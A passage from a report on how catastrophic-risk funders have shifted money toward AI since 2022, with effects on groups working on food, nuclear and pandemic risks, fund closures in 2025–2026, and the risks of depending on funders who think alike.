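Funders may have pulled these groups towards AI, or both groups and funders may have noticed that AI was becoming more dangerous. The first explanation is clearly better for ORCG. Its staff repeatedly said they wanted to keep working on food and pandemics, but they couldn't find anyone to fund that work.

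The Simon Institute is harder to judge. In November 2022, FTX, one of its biggest funders, collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute could therefore have turned to AI in 2023 because of either funding or the evidence. Open Philanthropy's grant was for general support, so the institute could in principle have spent it on other risks, such as volcanoes, but its leaders would have known which area the funder expected to keep funding.

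People who get no money from the British and American funders have also become more worried about AI, including the experts in the UN's surveys and, after the Medicare breach, the Australian government. This is good evidence that something in the world has changed. But that change does not explain why work on other dangers should lose funding, since a nuclear winter is no less likely than it was in 2022.

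A larger AI risk could still reduce funding for food research when budgets are fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder divides $10 million between AI and food research in proportion to their importance, initially 6 to 4. If AI becomes twice as important, the ratio changes to 12 to 4, and food research drops from $4 million to $2.5 million. But if the budget also doubles, food research gets $5 million. With the doubled budget, it would get less than the original $4 million only if AI had become more than about 2.7 times as important.

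Budgets have been growing. Tallinn's fund expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34 million. In its 2024 round, it recommended $424,000 for Global Shield alone, more than the high estimate for the whole category of other catastrophes in 2025. One grant is weak evidence of a trend, especially since Global Shield may not have applied again. Still, funders' preferences seem to explain this difference better than a simple response to growing AI risk does.

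Funders also give practical reasons. When EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund in 2026, it said it would support nuclear and biosecurity projects only where they involve AI, because it saw fewer opportunities in those fields and had limited expertise in them. Its limited expertise has no bearing on how serious those risks are, and its claim about opportunities is open to question. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026) reports that a new group of nuclear funders received nearly 500 applications and chose 12. Many of the rejected applications may have been poor, but they show that many people wanted to do the work.

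Working on AI does not guarantee a grant either. Ulloa's *Effective AI Awareness* proposed that ORCG interview Latin American officials about AI risk and then design briefings for them. The full project would have cost at least $90,000. ORCG was willing to start with $10,000 but raised nothing. Funders may have doubted that interviewing officials would reduce the risk, or they may prefer groups closer to the companies that build AI.

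Funders could settle much of this by publishing how they scored rejected applications in each field. If food projects scored as well as before but lost to better AI projects, the changing risk would be a reasonable explanation. If no evaluator understood food projects well enough to score them, funders' habits would be to blame. It would also help to know how groups spend money that carries no expectations, such as a bequest, because a director who still chose AI would presumably believe in it.

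EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI companies could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned charitable spending. If that happens and groups studying famine still shrink, it will be hard to attribute their decline to a lack of money. Granted AI's *SFF-2025 S-Process Grant Round* lists a climate-change theme for 2026, so Tallinn's fund may already be broadening its focus.

### Closures and moves in 2025 and 2026

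The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Averaging roughly $42,000, these grants suited small groups such as the Existential Risk Observatory. The departing manager says in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the team had other valuable work to do and that unusual grants caused legal difficulties. The fund already focused mostly on AI, so its successor's narrower rules partly formalize that focus.

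Longview closed its Emerging Challenges Fund the same year, having granted more than $3.5 million from it since August 2022 for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview Philanthropy explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention, and that it is better at advising major donors. The two closures removed funds whose rules covered more than AI, though neither fund closed mainly because other risks were judged to have become less important.

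Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) describes the effect on ordinary donors. The charity had relied on these two funds to choose where donations for catastrophic risks should go. Of the eight possible replacements it approached for evaluation, only a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy was ready. It plans more evaluations in early 2027 and will hold back at least some of the donations until then.

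The Center on Long-Term Risk's former Swiss backer closed in 2025, and the center cut back its community work when staff left. The center sought $400,000 to expand again in 2026 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025), so it seems to have had a difficult year but not to be closing. ORCG's disaster work may have stopped altogether.

Groups can be fragile for reasons other than dependence on British and American funders and ideas. The International Risk Governance Council started in Geneva in 2003 as an independent foundation, later moved to a university in Lausanne, and closed in 2023. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025) describe its 20 years in *The International Risk Governance Council*.

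### What shared funders give and what they cost

Core funders can act quickly. Tallinn's fund pays some applicants an advance before its evaluators finish. ILINA's advance was $210,000, more than half of its eventual grant, and ALLFED's was $40,000, more than the $30,000 the evaluators later recommended. A Kenyan group applying to a government ministry would probably not be paid that soon.

British and American funders can also be demanding, which is useful when results are hard to measure. In its first year the Simon Institute asked EA Funds for about $600,000 and got $46,000, because the evaluators wanted to see a small version work first. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found the institute promising but thought its record was too short. This frustrated the founders, but a funder in Geneva with no knowledge of the field might have paid for a large programme that achieved little.

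Evaluators who share an outlook tend to leave the same gaps in funding. According to Longterm Wiki, Coefficient Giving's work on global catastrophic risks falls largely under its AI and biosecurity funds, with a third fund for work that cuts across the field. A group that wants to plan for a volcanic winter in Brazil has to present its project as something broader or seek funding elsewhere.

Having several funders protects a group less when those funders think alike. Suppose four funders each provide a quarter of a group's budget, and each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four leave in the same year is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. If they all follow the same view of which risks matter, the chance is close to 1 in 5, about the same as with a single funder.

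Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, are among the core's donors now choosing grants through Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026. Its first round is expected to give out $15 million to $25 million. Each donor can decide which evaluators to trust, so their choices can differ. The platform also accepts individuals as well as groups outside the United States, which removes a practical obstacle for researchers in places like Nairobi or Bogotá.

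Tallinn's fund has tried to reduce dependence on itself by promising some groups extra money if they find other donors. This suits a group in Berkeley with rich supporters nearby better than one in Guatemala. Disaster agencies and universities are more promising sources of money for regional groups, though they would have their own preferences. A civil-protection ministry might pay ORCG to study food reserves but not to work on AI.
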